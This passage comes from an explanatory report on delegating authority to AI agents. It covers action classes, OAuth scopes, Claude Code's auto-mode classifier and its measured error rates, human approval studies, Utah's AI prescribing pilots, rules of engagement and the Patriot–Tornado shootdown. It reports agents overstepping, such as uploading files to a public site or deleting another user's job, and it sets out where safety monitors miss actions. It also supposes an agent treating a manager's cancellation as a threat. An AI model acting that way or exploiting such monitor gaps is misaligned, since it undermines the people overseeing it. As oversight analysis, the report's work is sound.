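| Send staff records outside the company | No | All staff | Deny |
| Change its own limits or switch off its log | Yes, if someone notices | The whole company | Deny |

The last row is in the deny class, even though a setting is easy to change back, because the company may not find out what else it needs to undo once the log is off.

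Surapani and colleagues suggest a stricter division, in which a person must approve every payment, as well as deletions, external messages, changes to permissions and software releases. A company that wants its agent to buy paper without approval has to relax this rule for small, returnable orders. They also warn against using a risk score to override a fixed ban. A company can use the score to decide whether a permitted action needs extra approval, but a low score shouldn't be grounds for releasing the staff records.

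The company needs a rule for actions that fit two classes, and the safest is to apply the stricter class. Any action not on the list should require approval. "Ask" works only when somebody is there to answer. An agent that works overnight could hold its requests until morning, or the company could treat "ask" as "deny" until staff return.

A class grant is easy to withdraw in part. If the agent starts writing strange emails, the company can revoke its permission to send email and let it keep placing orders. An auditor can check each action against its class without knowing why the agent took it, but that check won't show her whether the company needed the action. The company also needs a cumulative limit alongside its limits on single actions, as in a signing schedule.

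Classes of action that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that is allowed to read a user's calendar, location, email and contacts. By combining these sources, it could infer relationships that none of them reveals alone. The researchers consider how to limit such combinations one of the field's main unsolved problems.

### What an OAuth scope leaves out

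Most online services already grant access by class. Under the OAuth standard, a program asks for one or more scopes, which are short labels for kinds of access. If the user agrees, the program receives a token with those labels, and the service checks the program's requests against them. A token with the scope `files.read` lets the program read files, and one with `email.send` lets it send email.

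Suppose the office manager asks the agent to find out what the company paid for desks last year, and the agent receives `files.read` for the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that this scope doesn't specify the purpose, the relevant documents, who may receive their contents, how often the agent may use it, or that access ends with the task. The file service would therefore let the agent open a list of planned redundancies as well as a desk invoice. If the agent also has `email.send`, neither scope would stop it from forwarding that list to a vendor.

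A service could offer narrower scopes, but somebody would have to foresee each one, and few users would read a consent screen with a line for every folder, purpose and recipient. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request permission for one transaction and list the details in separate fields. This works well for details that a service can check, such as an amount and a payee. Surapani and colleagues consider it only a partial remedy, because someone or something still has to translate "find out what we paid for desks" into those fields.

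The difficulty depends partly on where the check happens. A file service can reliably block a request, but it usually has little information about the task behind it. Software that runs beside the agent has access to the user's instructions, but the agent may be able to bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Much of the checking in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, happens separately from the agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, handles most of those permission requests automatically. In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

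Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) sets out three tiers:

1. **Safe tools.** The agent can read files and search text without a check, because these tools can't change anything. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as permission to run a program that tidies code, also apply here.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without a check. Version control, which keeps earlier versions, lets the user review the changes.
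3. **Everything else.** A classifier, which is a second AI model, allows or blocks each remaining action. These include shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of subagents.

The second tier relies on actions being reversible, but they aren't always, because version control can restore only work saved to it. Anthropic has since started telling the classifier whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it.

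The classifier came with more than 20 block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by disabling logs or editing the agent's own permissions
- trusting things without a basis, such as running code from an unknown project or searching for passwords that happen to work
- avoiding review or interfering with other people's work on shared systems

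Many of these rules depend on an action's destination. By default, the classifier treats only the agent's current project as trusted, but a company can add its own storage, websites and code repositories. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to upload the same file to a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the second upload and asked the user what to do.

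The classifier applies its rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents for people who configure it. Hard denials come first, and no request from the user can override them. Sending private data outside is one of these, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft denials come next, and they can be lifted either by an exception, such as one for installing software that the project already lists as necessary, or by the user asking for the exact action.

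A vague request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which replaces a project's shared history with the agent's version. The user would have to ask for it specifically, as in "force-push this branch". In another example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

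The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a command it should block, and removes tool outputs because a web page could contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

The classifier separately checks each task when the main agent hands it to a subagent. The subagent receives the task where the user's message would normally be, so every task appears to have the user's approval.

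When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. If it is running without a user, it stops.

### What the classifier gets wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. In March 2026 Anthropic reported these error rates:

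| Test cases | Number | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Allowed the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager agent is trying to help but does more than the user authorised. The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks, but the classifier then lets through more of these overeager actions. If Anthropic had kept the stricter filter, it would have needlessly blocked about one in 12 checked actions (8.5%), and users might well have switched the whole system off.

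The 17% figure is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

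All classes of action have this limit. Force-pushing belongs to the same class whoever asks for it, but whether the user agreed to it depends on the task and what they said. A company that sorts actions by effect therefore still has to interpret vague requests, as it would with a task grant. It can make this easier by requiring users to name the effect they consent to. "Sort out the chairs" would then not allow the purchasing agent to cancel another department's order.

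Anthropic judges the 17% against what users did before. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all permission checks, but it may be worse for someone who read every command carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How classes grow too wide

Few people seem to read every command carefully for long. Claude Code users can write rules that permanently allow certain shell commands. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had broad rules such as `python:*`, which lets the agent run anything through Python.

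Someone who writes a rule letting an agent run Python without approval probably wants to stop approving the same few scripts. But Python will run whatever code the agent writes, including code that deletes folders or uploads files, so in practice the user has unintentionally permitted nearly everything their own account can do.

The share of people writing their own rules was also rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

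Suppose a company lets its agent buy anything under $200 from approved vendors, and one of those vendors sells gift cards. The agent could buy a gift card under this rule and then use it for purchases outside the class. Before approving a class, the company should check for items like this, which turn a narrow permission into a general one.

Auto mode suspends the broadest rules until the user leaves it. *Auto Mode*, from the documentation of another coding agent, Qwen Code, describes the same precaution. A narrow rule can still let through a harmful option that its author didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this is somewhat slower.

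Rules that match text can also be too narrow. A user who wants to approve every upload of code can require approval for commands that begin with `git push`. But the rule won't apply if the agent uses a command that does the same thing with a folder name between those two words. Both forms are ordinary, so the agent can bypass the rule without trying to. Anthropic suggests adding a program that inspects the full command.

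The company also has to control who can widen a class. In auto mode, a developer's personal exception can override one of the organisation's soft denials. To set a ban that no developer can lift, the company has to put it in centrally managed settings, where Claude Code applies it before the classifier runs. Claude Code also ignores auto-mode rules stored in a project's own folder, because otherwise a downloaded project could include its own permissions.

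Banning an action in the agent's instructions is weaker than blocking it in the surrounding software. Anthropic explains that instructions affect what Claude tries to do, while the software determines what it can do.

### What people should approve

The broad rules are partly a reaction to how often agents ask for permission. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to those it published in August. These high rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts, because most of the commands were probably safe. Testing that would require knowing which commands were dangerous.

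Anthropic arranged such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

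People also did worse as the prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click through quickly are also more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could account for some of the drop. Limiting each person to a few prompts a day might help, but these testers still wouldn't be reliable reviewers, because they let through about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

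Planted prompts measure attention well because the researchers know the right answer and can give the same commands to people and to the classifier. They can't measure how often a real agent proposes something dangerous. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete a month of their work. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while the classifier's typical mistake in March was misjudging whether the user had agreed.

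Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This makes it less likely that the whole difference arose because the testers had little at stake. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap auto mode caused.

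In plan mode, the agent can explore a project but can't edit it until the user approves its plan. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts.

The 13-fold difference is in how often people say no, and it doesn't show that they judge plans more accurately. Many of those users may have simply preferred another approach. The comparison also didn't test whether users would notice a dangerous step planted in a plan, and one could be easy to miss in a long plan. The 39% figure does suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them. Users know better than anyone whether a plan fits what they want, while judging a shell command often requires technical knowledge.

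For the branch office, the head of facilities could approve one plan that lists the furniture, the vendors and the total cost, instead of answering a prompt for each returnable item. The ordering system would check that every order matches the plan. She would still get a separate prompt for each of the few orders that nobody can undo.

Those prompts should contain enough to support a decision. Surapani and colleagues want them to show the action and its details, the data involved, the sources that influenced the agent, and choices other than yes and no. One might read:

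> The agent wants to order 12 made-to-measure desks for $9,600. The vendor doesn't accept returns and isn't on the approved list. The agent found the vendor through a web search. You can approve just this order, change it, ask for other vendors, or refuse.

Companies that use auto mode have made similar choices about which decisions to leave to people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three examples. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets the agent code freely but checks its reviews of colleagues' work before sending them. Nuro's engineers also ban the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. At Gusto, a software company for small businesses, an engineer checks each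 action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they are more useful as examples of sensible classes than as evidence that the classes work.

The class of actions that needs human approval may be fairly small. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions. Most actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as messages to outside recipients. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped approving routine actions one by one and started watching for problems, which suits reversible work but doesn't help once an email has been sent.

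### Loosening review in stages

A company can later change its decision about whether a class of action needs approval. In October 2026 Utah authorised a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, with less review as it builds up a track record.

The class is narrow, since the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The one-year pilot covers mild to moderate acne, and a doctor sees the severe or complex cases (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Patients must be adults living in Utah, and they answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone.

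ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
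| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None stated |

To move up a stage, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Each move reduces supervision but leaves the list of treatments unchanged. The decision attached to the class changes from "ask" to "allow, and check everything later", and then to "allow, and check some of it later".

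The patient counts are small for a medical test. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% after 500 patients without one. The first stage can catch frequent errors but not rare, serious ones. Nolla's choice of acne, which it calls well understood and low-risk, matters more to safety than the number of patients.

The 95% target is also hard to interpret, because a physician who approves out of habit would agree with the system nearly every time. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts. Having two physicians review each case independently should help. So would Anthropic's method, which Nolla could apply by occasionally adding wrong prescriptions to the queue, withholding them from patients whatever the physicians decide, and counting how many the physicians catch.

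In January, Utah began an earlier pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, objected at the time that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Sunil reports that Bressman and other critics don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The comparison overstates what Utah granted, because a medical licence lets a person practise most of medicine, while each pilot covers one class of prescriptions. Rigorous testing is just as reasonable a requirement for a narrow class, though the tests can be narrower too.

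Utah sets other limits on such permissions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to an AI product only for a limited, supervised period and together with the agency that regulates the field. Each agreement must state its scope, its safeguards and the reports the office will use to audit it. The state's Medical Board has still raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised.

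In the Doctronic pilot, clinicians review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before the system may act alone in that class, according to *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. A company should likewise count its purchasing agent's orders separately for each class of purchase, because 250 good orders for paper are very little evidence that the agent can choose a desk.

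## How armed forces delegate the use of force

Utah's regulators can take months to decide whether to loosen their supervision of an AI system, but a soldier at a checkpoint may have a few seconds to decide whether to shoot at a car, and nobody can reverse that decision. Armed forces therefore make much of this decision in advance through rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, against what and on whose authority troops may use force.

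### How commanders build the rules

US forces work from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 and published in part. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, is a set of model rules that any country can adapt. For each subject, the drafter chooses wording that either prohibits or permits an action, and fills in details such as the targets or the place.

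Under the US rules, a commander always has the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they have orders to protect. It includes force used directly to obstruct those forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, so soldiers judge it from everything they know at the time. Any response in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, and if time allows, soldiers should first give a warning and a chance to withdraw.

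Those tests depend on what someone is doing, but a senior authority can also declare a whole force hostile. US troops may then attack its members without waiting for a hostile act, though not members who are wounded or surrendering. The decision is then faster but depends almost entirely on identifying the target correctly.

Beyond self-defence, the US rules let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission unless someone higher up has restricted it or reserved the decision. Some powers belong to the President, the Secretary of Defense or the combatant commander, who typically runs all US operations in one region. For example, police forces routinely use tear gas, but a 1975 executive order requires American troops to get the President's approval before using it in war. Tear gas is less deadly than a rifle, but an enemy could mistake it for a more dangerous chemical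 weapon and retaliate with one. As with the reserved matters in a signing schedule, an action may be kept for a senior person for reasons other than its size.

Subordinate commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them, as in attenuation. They must report any restrictions they add to rules approved by the Secretary of Defense. Few companies would think to ask for such reports, but senior leaders learn from them that their forces have less freedom than they intended.

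A commander who needs more authority asks for it. The Sanremo handbook sets out a procedure with separate messages for requesting a rule, authorising it and putting it into effect. Until the answer arrives, the existing rules apply and the right of self-defence covers most emergencies.

### A short set of rules

An invented set for a platoon guarding a port might read:

> Mission: Protect the port while aid ships unload food.
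>
> Commander's intent: The food reaches the city, and the residents still trust us when we leave.
>
> Area and period: The port and the water within 2 km of it, until 6 a.m. on 30 June.
>
> 1. Nothing in these rules limits your right to defend yourself and your unit.
> 2. You may stop and search any boat in the area.
> 3. You may use force, including deadly force if necessary, against anyone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent towards the aid ships or their crews.
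> 4. You may not use mortars or shoot at aircraft without the task force commander's approval.
> 5. You may not pursue a boat out of the area.
> 6. Send requests for more authority to the task force commander. These rules apply until you receive an answer.

In practice, the mission and the intent usually appear in a separate operation order. Together the documents combine several units of delegation:

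| Part | What it is | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | A task | What the platoon is there to do, and when the job is over |
| Rules 2 to 4 | Action classes | Which kinds of target and force the platoon may choose, and which need approval |
| Area, period and rule 5 | Conditions | Where and until when the permissions apply |
| Commander's intent | An outcome | Which of the permitted actions the platoon should prefer |

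Suppose a speedboat races towards an aid ship and ignores a warning, and the lieutenant concludes that its crew means to attack. Rule 3 then permits her platoon to fire. If the boat flees, the threat has ended, and rule 5 forbids a chase. If the boat stops beside a crowded ferry and still has a gunman aboard, rule 3 may permit a shot, but the commander's intent gives her a good reason to move the aid ship instead.

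US military doctrine describes commander's intent as a statement of the purpose and desired end state, which lets subordinates act without further orders when the plan fails. It helps the lieutenant choose among actions she is already permitted to take, but it doesn't authorize any others. If she thinks mortars would get the food through sooner, she still has to ask for permission to use them. The company's instruction to keep its offices stocked at the lowest cost came with no rules about which actions were permitted.

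### What the US requires of autonomous weapons

A lieutenant can work out what her commander would want near a crowded ferry, but a weapon that selects its own targets needs limits that its designers can build in and test. The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

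Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. A robotaxi does something similar at the edge of its operational design domain. If the enemy is jamming the link to the operator, the weapon can comply only by ending the engagement.

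The directive also distinguishes choosing a target from choosing a class of targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. So an operator who launches a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the weapon. Similarly, a company that lets an agent order any approved stationery has chosen the class but left the individual purchases to the agent.

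Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. This rule works like the transition envelope in an agent-wide grant. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that target objects, not people, to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

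Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons, and cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. That may be partly because the directive's categories depend on intended use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The hardware gives commanders access to autonomous operation, but they have no authority to use it without the required approval.

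Any of these requirements may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In mid-August *DoW Issuances*, the renamed Department of War's official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version without changes. That version was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original.

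The memorandum also affects who can withdraw an AI system's authority. It tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House regards a vendor's ability to shut off such a system as a threat to the chain of command, although the same ability is a useful safeguard in an office.

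The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to turn part of the directive into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve. The bill's requirement to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress is easier to enforce, because an auditor can check whether a report exists.

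### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants international law to set firmer boundaries. In its 2021 position, it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects their users can't adequately understand and predict. For the rest, it proposed limits on:

- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
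- how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
- the situations of use, for example only where no civilians are present

It also wants people to supervise each weapon closely enough to intervene and switch it off in time.

The US directive lets commanders and operators decide how long and over what area a weapon operates. The Red Cross would restrict those choices by law, partly so that a person can still judge each specific attack. An operator who activates a weapon for ten minutes over empty sea can predict what it will encounter much better than one who activates it for a week over a province. The limit on scale instead caps the damage if that judgement is wrong, much as a cumulative spending limit would.

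### The Tornado that a Patriot battery took for a missile

In March 2003, a US Patriot battery, an air-defence unit with its own radar and missiles, shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. Limits on time and place would not have prevented this, because the battery was operating where and when it was supposed to. It fired at what its computer had labelled as a permitted kind of target.

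The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The battery was watching for Iraqi missiles when its system classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

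The rule they followed is a good one for real anti-radiation missiles. Such a missile has nobody aboard, and a crew that waits for permission from headquarters may die. But the rule was only as good as the label, and the board found several reasons why the crew acted on a wrong one:

- The criteria for the label were very broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have used, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
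- The rules of engagement weren't robust enough to prevent the crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had mislabelled.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft nearby.
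- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

The missing reply was weak evidence that the Tornado was a missile, though it must have looked like confirmation. Missiles never reply, but neither do friendly aircraft with broken equipment, so the check could not protect those aircraft. Waiting might have helped more, because the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

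The crew also needed to know how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose a system recognises every real missile but also labels a fraction p of friendly flights as missiles. With M missiles and N friendly flights, the share of its missile labels that are correct is:

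M / (M + pN)

Suppose a system encounters 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, and labels all the missiles correctly. If it mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it produces 41 false labels, and only 18% of its missile labels are correct. At one in 10,000, the share rises to 69%. These error rates are invented, and a real calculation would treat each kind of missile separately and allow for several batteries tracking the same flight. But a system that is nearly always right about aircraft can still be wrong about most of the "missiles" it reports, because friendly flights far outnumber missiles. On 2 April 2003, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

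In the gift-card example, the company's rule covered too much. Here the permitted class was reasonable, but the aircraft didn't belong in it. This kind of failure is hard to detect afterwards, because a log would show a missile label, no reply and a permitted launch. An investigator who checks the launch only against the label will conclude that the crew obeyed the rule. She also needs the evidence behind the label, which for the Tornado was its speed and path and the criteria in the computer.

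The shoot-down would count as an unintended engagement under the 2023 directive, but the directive's senior review would probably not have applied. A battery is semi-autonomous if its crew selects each target, and one that fires automatically under supervision to defend a base falls under the exemption for local defence. The directive's testing requirements apply in either case. Senator Gallego (2026) has asked the defence secretary how the updated directive will prevent friendly fire, including when people act on targeting recommendations from AI.

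The Tornado case suggests that he is right to ask about recommendations too. A person approved that launch, but the decisive mistake came earlier, in the classification. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control when AI leaves less time to intervene. The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would bring the classification software under the same rules as the missile.

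A purchasing agent can make the same kind of mistake with less serious consequences. Suppose it may order returnable supplies under $200, and a vendor's catalogue wrongly lists custom-printed notebooks as returnable. The rule is sensible, but if the agent orders the notebooks, the company can't return them. The company should state in the grant what evidence the agent needs to treat an item as returnable. Preferably, it should also require a second source that wouldn't share the first one's error, such as the vendor's signed terms rather than another page of the same catalogue. If the sources disagree, the agent should ask, since an order for notebooks can nearly always wait, whereas the Patriot crew had to consider that waiting might get them killed.

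### What carries over to AI agents

Reserved powers are easy to apply to AI agents, because a purchasing system can enforce them just as it enforces signing limits. Expiry times are easy to apply too. A platoon has to remember that its rules end at 6 a.m. on 30 June, but a payment system can stop accepting an agent's credential at that time.

Requests to a higher authority also work, as they do under a task grant. Each request should include the reason the current rules are insufficient. If several requests share the same reason, the standing grant probably needs revision. The procedure doesn't help with decisions that can't wait, so the company has to settle those beforehand or leave them to people.

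The parts of the rules that rely on judgement are harder to copy. "Hostile intent" works as a rule because soldiers have learned from shared training and experience what a threat looks like. A similar rule for a purchasing agent, such as "don't buy from vendors who seem dishonest", would depend on how the agent reads material that a dishonest vendor wrote. Current AI agents can often infer what a principal wants, and the company can use that ability as armed forces use commander's intent, to help the agent choose among permitted purchases. The company shouldn't let the agent decide, by its own interpretation, which purchases are permitted.

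Soldiers also have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders and a duty to obey lawful ones, including rules of engagement, and a court martial can punish them for disobeying lawful orders. Both duties make up for defects in the written rules. Developers can train an AI agent to refuse harmful instructions, but no court can punish the agent for obeying them. A company could partly replace the soldier's refusal by having someone other than its author review each grant of authority before it takes effect.

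The right of self-defence should not carry over to AI agents. Soldiers keep it whatever else their orders forbid, because their lives are at stake and a request for permission might take too long. A purchasing agent has no comparable claim. If the company gave it standing permission to do whatever is necessary to protect its work, the agent could treat a manager's attempt to cancel an order as a threat and place the order again.

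## Granting authority to reach an outcome

Telling an AI system to keep every office stocked at the lowest total cost comes close to permitting it to do whatever is necessary, because the goal alone rules out almost nothing. The company therefore has to set the limits elsewhere in the grant of authority.

### Writing the grant

The company first decides how to measure the outcome. Cost alone isn't enough, because the AI system could minimize it by buying nothing for the office, so the grant of authority also needs to set a minimum level of service.

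The company then chooses a period long enough for good decisions to improve the outcome. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a competition in which AI agents invent real businesses and try to earn the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. It lost $89 on average. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised heavily and lost $203 on average. Its advertising might have become profitable over a year, but doing almost nothing lost the least money over three days.

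The budget should count ongoing commitments at their full value, as a signing limit does. The company also lists forbidden means, names someone other than the agent to measure the result, and decides what happens if the agent fails. For office supplies, that gives:

> From 1 January to 31 December, the purchasing agent may choose how to keep the company's four offices supplied at the lowest total cost. Each office must have every item on the attached list on at least 98% of working days. The agent may commit at most $60,000, including payments due after the year ends. It may not mislead vendors, share staff data, dispose of company property or sign contracts longer than a year. The finance team calculates the cost from invoices, and office managers record shortages. If the agent misses the target or uses up the budget, it places no new orders and the head of facilities takes over its open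 contracts.

### Why leave the means open

The main advantage is that the company doesn't have to foresee how the agent will reach the outcome. An agent that can compare thousands of catalogues may find that one bulk delivery, divided among the offices by courier, costs less than four separate deliveries. A list of approved actions written in advance would probably have left this option out.

More capable agents make better use of the freedom. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and tells it that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance after a year. The model has to find its own suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average. The best models either negotiated persistently or found better suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about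 $63,000, so there is still much room for improvement.

Regulators make a similar choice between performance standards and prescribed means. A building code can require a wall to resist fire for an hour, or it can specify the material and thickness. The performance standard lets builders use cheaper or better materials that the regulator has never heard of.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that performance standards suit cases where the regulator can readily measure the result. If it can't, but the firms are similar enough for one method to suit them all, the regulator can prescribe that method. If neither condition holds, it can require firms to plan and document how they will control their own risks. The UN's safety case requirement for driverless cars is similar.

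By this standard, the cost of office supplies is a good subject for an outcome grant, because the finance team can calculate it from invoices. Honest treatment of vendors is a poor subject, because vendors may never find out that the agent deceived them.

### What a measure leaves out

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for a measured result makes an employee work harder to achieve it. If the duties compete for the same hours, the employee also puts less effort into the unmeasured ones.

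Suppose a human buyer has ten hours a week to divide between finding low prices and checking that chairs will last. The company can measure how much she saves on price, but not the losses she avoids by rejecting bad chairs.

| Hours on price | Hours on quality | Measured savings | Unmeasured losses avoided | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 5 | $800 | $800 | $1,600 |
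| 0 | 10 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

On a fixed salary, the buyer gains nothing by favouring either duty, so she will probably divide her time as her manager asks. A bonus of 10% of measured savings would pay her $80 for the even split and $100 for spending all ten hours on price. If she switches to earn the extra $20, the company loses $600 of benefit and pays a larger bonus. Doubling the bonus rate would give her a stronger incentive to switch.

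Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even when one duty is easy to measure. They also suggest giving the easily measured duties to some employees and the remaining duties to others.

An AI agent has no salary, but an instruction to minimise cost can have much the same effect as the bonus. An agent that ranks plans by cost will prefer the chair that is $20 cheaper and breaks a year sooner. Giving the agent more time costs little but doesn't help, because lack of time isn't why it neglects quality. The advice about dividing duties still applies, and the agent could look for low prices among goods whose quality an employee has already approved.

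### Project Vend

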